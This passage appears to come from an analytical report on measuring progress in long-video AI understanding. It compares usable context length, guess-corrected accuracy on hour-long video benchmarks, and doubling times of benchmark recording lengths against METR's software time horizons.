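Llama 4 Scout accepts the most text but can use the least, so a developer's stated limit is a poor guide to how much text a model can use. The usable lengths are also uncertain. Epoch AI lists two releases of Gemini 2.5 Pro with 25 March in their names, one at 123,000 tokens and the other at 14,000. The figure of 877,000 tokens for the June version is extrapolated, because the longest input in Fiction.liveBench is 192,000 tokens.

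The difficulty of the test matters even more. Epoch AI used the easiest setting of MRCR, which has one distracting passage in the conversation. In the hardest setting, which has seven, the same June version of Gemini 2.5 Pro scores above 80% only on inputs of 8,000 tokens, about a hundredth of the length the table gives for that model.

These figures don't carry over to video, because text tokens and image tokens hold different things. But the method would work for video if somebody tested models from several years on the same questions at the same frame rate. The text results suggest that the length of footage models accept and the length they can use could grow at very different rates.

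### Accuracy at a fixed length

Tracking scores at a fixed video length avoids most of these difficulties. The table gives the best results from the hour-long tests, corrected for guessing, so the figures are estimates of the share of questions a system answered correctly without guessing.

| Test | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1h-walk | 30% | 72% | – |
| Video-MME, long videos | 57% | 66% | 83% |
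| LVBench | 32% | 57% | 71% |

The 2024 starting result in the Video-MME row was measured without subtitles. With subtitles, it is 70%, so the gain over two years is 13 points instead of 26.

The correction makes some gains look larger. Heyward and colleagues say that performance on 1h-walk "almost doubled" in a year, but after the correction the 2025 result is 2.4 times the 2024 result.

None of this is a growth in length, but the horizon formula can convert it into one. If the slope β stays the same, the formula gives:

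doublings of the horizon = (L_2025 − L_2024) / β

Here L is the log-odds of success after correcting for guessing. On 1h-walk it rose from −0.84 to 0.97, a difference of 1.81. The number of doublings then depends on β:

| Slope β | Doublings in a year | Growth in the horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, as on METR's software tasks | 3.0 | 8-fold | 4 months |
| 0.18, as for Gemini 1.5 Pro on Video-MME | 10.1 | About 1,070-fold | 5 weeks |

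The winning team answered 20 more questions correctly than the winner a year earlier. That gain could mean the horizon grew 8-fold or more than 1,000-fold, depending on how steeply accuracy falls as videos get longer. A shallower slope gives the larger figure because, if length hardly affects accuracy, videos would have to be enormously longer to cancel out a modest gain. Both figures describe the same 20 questions, so the larger one shouldn't be read as faster progress.

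Measuring β on 1h-walk itself would not help much, since all of its videos last an hour or more and the test has only 59 questions. Both winning teams split the videos into shorter segments, so the gain partly reflects better ways of combining results from those segments.

Accuracy at a fixed length cannot rise above 100%, and the best system is only 13 points short of that on the long videos of Video-MME. Progress there will look slower from now on, even if models improve as quickly as before.

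### From three minutes to 105.6 hours

The fastest steady growth appears in the length of the benchmarks. Chen and colleagues list the longest recording in a number of datasets, including these:

| Date | Benchmark | Longest recording |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | EgoSchema | 3 minutes |
| May 2024 | Video-MME | 1 hour |
| March 2025 | EgoLife | 51.9 hours |
| March 2026 | MM-Lifelong | 105.6 hours |

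From the first to the last, the length grew by a factor of 105.6 × 60 / 3, or 2,112. That is 11 doublings in 31 months:

31 months / log₂ 2,112 = 31 / 11.0 = 2.8 months per doubling

The 2.8-month doubling time is calculated correctly, but it measures growth in how much footage researchers chose to include in a test. It would be misleading to say that the length of video AI understands doubles at that rate, because the calculation doesn't account for how well any model did. When MM-Lifelong came out, the best system correctly answered fewer than a fifth of the questions about the test's longest recording.

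Researchers could have chosen longer videos earlier. EgoSchema's clips come from Ego4D, a collection of more than 3,000 hours of footage from wearable cameras that was already available in 2022. In 2024, HourVideo used recordings of up to two hours from the same collection. These were up to 40 times as long as EgoSchema's clips and required no new filming.

Chen and colleagues could have gone further than 105.6 hours. They considered a part spanning years, using material such as sports archives, but decided against it because a model might already know the match results. They also point out that length alone does not make a test complex, since a hundred-year recording of an unchanging scene could contain almost no information. Adding such a recording to a benchmark would still shorten the doubling time to a few weeks.

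The rate changes again if one compares the same two benchmarks by a different kind of length:

| Kind of length | EgoSchema | MM-Lifelong | Growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar span | 3 minutes | 51 days | About 24,500-fold | 2.1 months |
| Footage | 3 minutes | 105.6 hours | About 2,100-fold | 2.8 months |
| Evidence | 100 seconds | 8.5 minutes | About 5-fold | 13 months |

The evidence lengths are a median for EgoSchema and an average for MM-Lifelong. A few long passages raise the average, so comparing medians would probably show even less growth. The amount of video a person must watch to confirm an answer has therefore grown far more slowly than the length of the full video.

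The growth rate also depends on the dates chosen. The longest recording doubled about every two months between EgoSchema and Video-MME, but only once in a year between EgoLife and MM-Lifelong. Someone who started the series in 2025 would conclude that progress had slowed sharply, even though scores on these recordings rose a great deal in 2026.

The longest benchmarks are also not typical. *Infinite Video Understanding* (2025) notes that most research still uses videos measured in minutes, even when researchers call them long. Videos in the best-known benchmark, Video-MME, average 17 minutes, while those in its 2026 successor, Video-MME-v2, average about ten. Growth in average length between the two versions would therefore be negative, even though the builders made the second test harder by using better questions with the shorter videos.

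Benchmark length is somewhat related to what models can do. There was little reason to test models on a week of video while they still failed on an hour, and captions that take little compute to generate have made it practical to run a system on a hundred hours. But a longer benchmark can appear either because models mastered the previous one or because researchers wanted a test that models would fail, and the length alone doesn't show which.

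The doubling times for video and software measure different things, though the rates look close. Video length doubled every 2.8 months. For software, METR first estimated a doubling every seven months, and its 2026 update, according to *METR Time Horizons*, implies growth of about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. The software figures track how long people take to do tasks that agents complete in half of their attempts. The video figure tracks the playing time of recordings that researchers selected, whether or not any model could answer questions about them.
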